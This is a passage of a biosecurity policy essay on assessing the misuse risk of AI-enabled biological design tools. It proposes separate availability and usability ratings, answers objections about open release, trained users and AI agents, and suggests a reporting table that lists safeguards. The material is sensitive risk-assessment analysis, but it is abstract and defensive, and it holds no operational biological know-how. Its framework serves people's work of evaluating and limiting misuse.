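One argument for giving availability most of the weight is that open release is permanent, while usability could change within a month. Zakaria and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* both stress the permanence of open release.

This is a strong argument about whether to release a tool. The developer should consider everyone who might be able to use it later, not just those who can use it now. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent will raise Tool A's usability to 0.4 within two years. The expected number of successful users at that point is

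0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 3,600 = 1,845

which is about 20 times today's number. The developer of a hosted tool faces the same uncertainty but can respond by tightening access.

Giving availability a heavier weight is a poor way to express this. If availability counts for 80% of the score, Tool A gets 4.2 and Tool C gets 3, but any other tools with the same ratings get the same scores, including open tools that agents never learn to run. It is better to record separately whether the developer can withdraw the tool, and to forecast usability explicitly. Availability will hardly fall after an open release, so assessors most need to keep measuring usability.

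### Trained users

Another objection is that novices are not the main concern. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that biological tools take technical expertise to use effectively, so the risk comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to create a biological threat. Halstead (2024) noted that thousands of people could already make viruses from scratch without AI.

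Trained users may well matter more, even when there are few of them. The figure of 0.01 for Tool A describes novices. Suppose 200 trained protein designers also try it and 60% of those who obtain it succeed:

200 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 108

That is more than the 90 successes among 10,000 novices, and the 108 would be much better prepared for the laboratory work. But this is a reason to measure usability for each kind of user, not to merge it with availability. Experts find many tools easy to use, so availability is the main barrier for them. A single score based on novices would understate the risk from Tool A.

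Success rates may also be too crude to show how much a tool helps experts. The Frontier Model Forum expects that sophisticated groups could use agents to remove bottlenecks. If an agent cuts a week's work to a day, the expert's success rate might not change, so an assessor should also report how long the task takes.

Some of the evidence in Peppin and colleagues is out of date because AI agents can now operate some of these tools. Their argument also mixes two kinds of skill. They list cell culture among the skills people need to use biological tools effectively, but it is a laboratory skill, and an AI agent that runs the software doesn't replace it. Their recommendation to study every stage from the idea to the finished harmful biological agent still holds, and separate ratings make it easier to follow.

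### Agents that run every tool

Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the Global Risk Index, told Transformer that people will soon send biology questions to agents, which will call on a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. If agents will soon operate every tool for everyone, measuring usability may seem a waste of effort.

The objection is correct in the extreme case where an agent makes all three tools equally usable, because their order would then depend only on availability. If each had a usability of 0.8, Tool A would have 7,200 successful users, Tool C 2,400 and Tool B 160.

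Agents do not yet remove the differences in usability between tools. They complete some steps every time and fail at others, and their success varies with the tool. An assessor would also have to measure usability to find out when the differences had disappeared. Even then, availability would have to cover the agent as well as the tool. If only half of the people who can download Tool A can get an agent that will do the work, the number who can use it falls from 7,200 to 3,600, plus a few who manage without an agent.

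### One number for triage

The most practical objection to separate ratings is that people who sort hundreds of tools want a single ranking. In a publication that uses composite indexes, the OECD calls them the best way to summarise separate pieces of qualitative information, but adds that users often misinterpret them because they can't see what went into the indexes.

To rank tools by a single number, an assessor can multiply the two probabilities instead of averaging ratings, and rank tools by the estimated number of successful users. A high probability can still compensate for a low one. For example, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3 both give 900 successes among 10,000 people. Compensation is appropriate here because the two tools have the same number of successful users.

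If nobody has measured the probabilities, rough ranges are enough for a first pass. For example, if experts estimate an open tool's usability at between 1% and 40%, and its availability is 0.9, between 90 and 3,600 of the 10,000 people would succeed. The wide range is a good reason to test that tool early, and an average score of 3 would not show it. The ranking also needs a separate estimate of how much harm the tool could contribute to, because a harmless program is not a priority even if it has a million users.

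The assessor can then publish the two parts next to the ranking, so readers get the summary and can still see where a tool scores low. The OECD handbook does this for Finland, which scores 74 overall on the technology index but only 19 for patents.

### A format for reporting

A useful report gives two ratings and the conditions under which they hold, including any agent. This is what two entries for Tool A might look like:

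| Field | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adult with no training in biology or programming | The same |
| Assistance allowed | Internet search | Internet search and one agent, with its name and version |
| Task | Redesign a harmless industrial enzyme to meet a target set in advance | The same |
| Date | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Availability | 90 of 100 people obtained the tool | 90 of 100 people obtained the tool and the agent |
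| Usability | 3 of 300 people succeeded (1%) | 40 of 100 people succeeded (40%) |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | The agent, but not the tool |

Raw counts show how precise the ratings are. Three successes in 300 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%. At those rates, about 20 to 260 of the 10,000 people would succeed without an agent, even if the availability figure is exact. Tool B's 160 falls within that range, so the assessor shouldn't claim that Tool B has more successful users than Tool A. With the agent, the range is about 2,700 to 4,500, well above Tool B's 160.

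The report should also list each safeguard under the rating it affects, so that readers know what to revise if it changes:

| Safeguard | Effect on availability | Effect on usability |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and approval | Fewer people can obtain the tool | None directly, though approved users may be more skilled |
| An agent that refuses some requests | Fewer people can use that agent for the task | None for people whose requests it accepts |
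| Leaving hazardous data out of training | None | The tool does worse on the tasks that depend on the data |
| A supervised API in place of a download | Depends on how strict the checks are | Usually rises, because the host runs the software |
| Screening of DNA orders | None | None, because it acts after the computer work |

Chan and colleagues conclude that data filtering alone is not enough to prevent misuse, so the entry for training data should lower the usability rating only if a test shows that people or agents do worse on a suitable harmless task.
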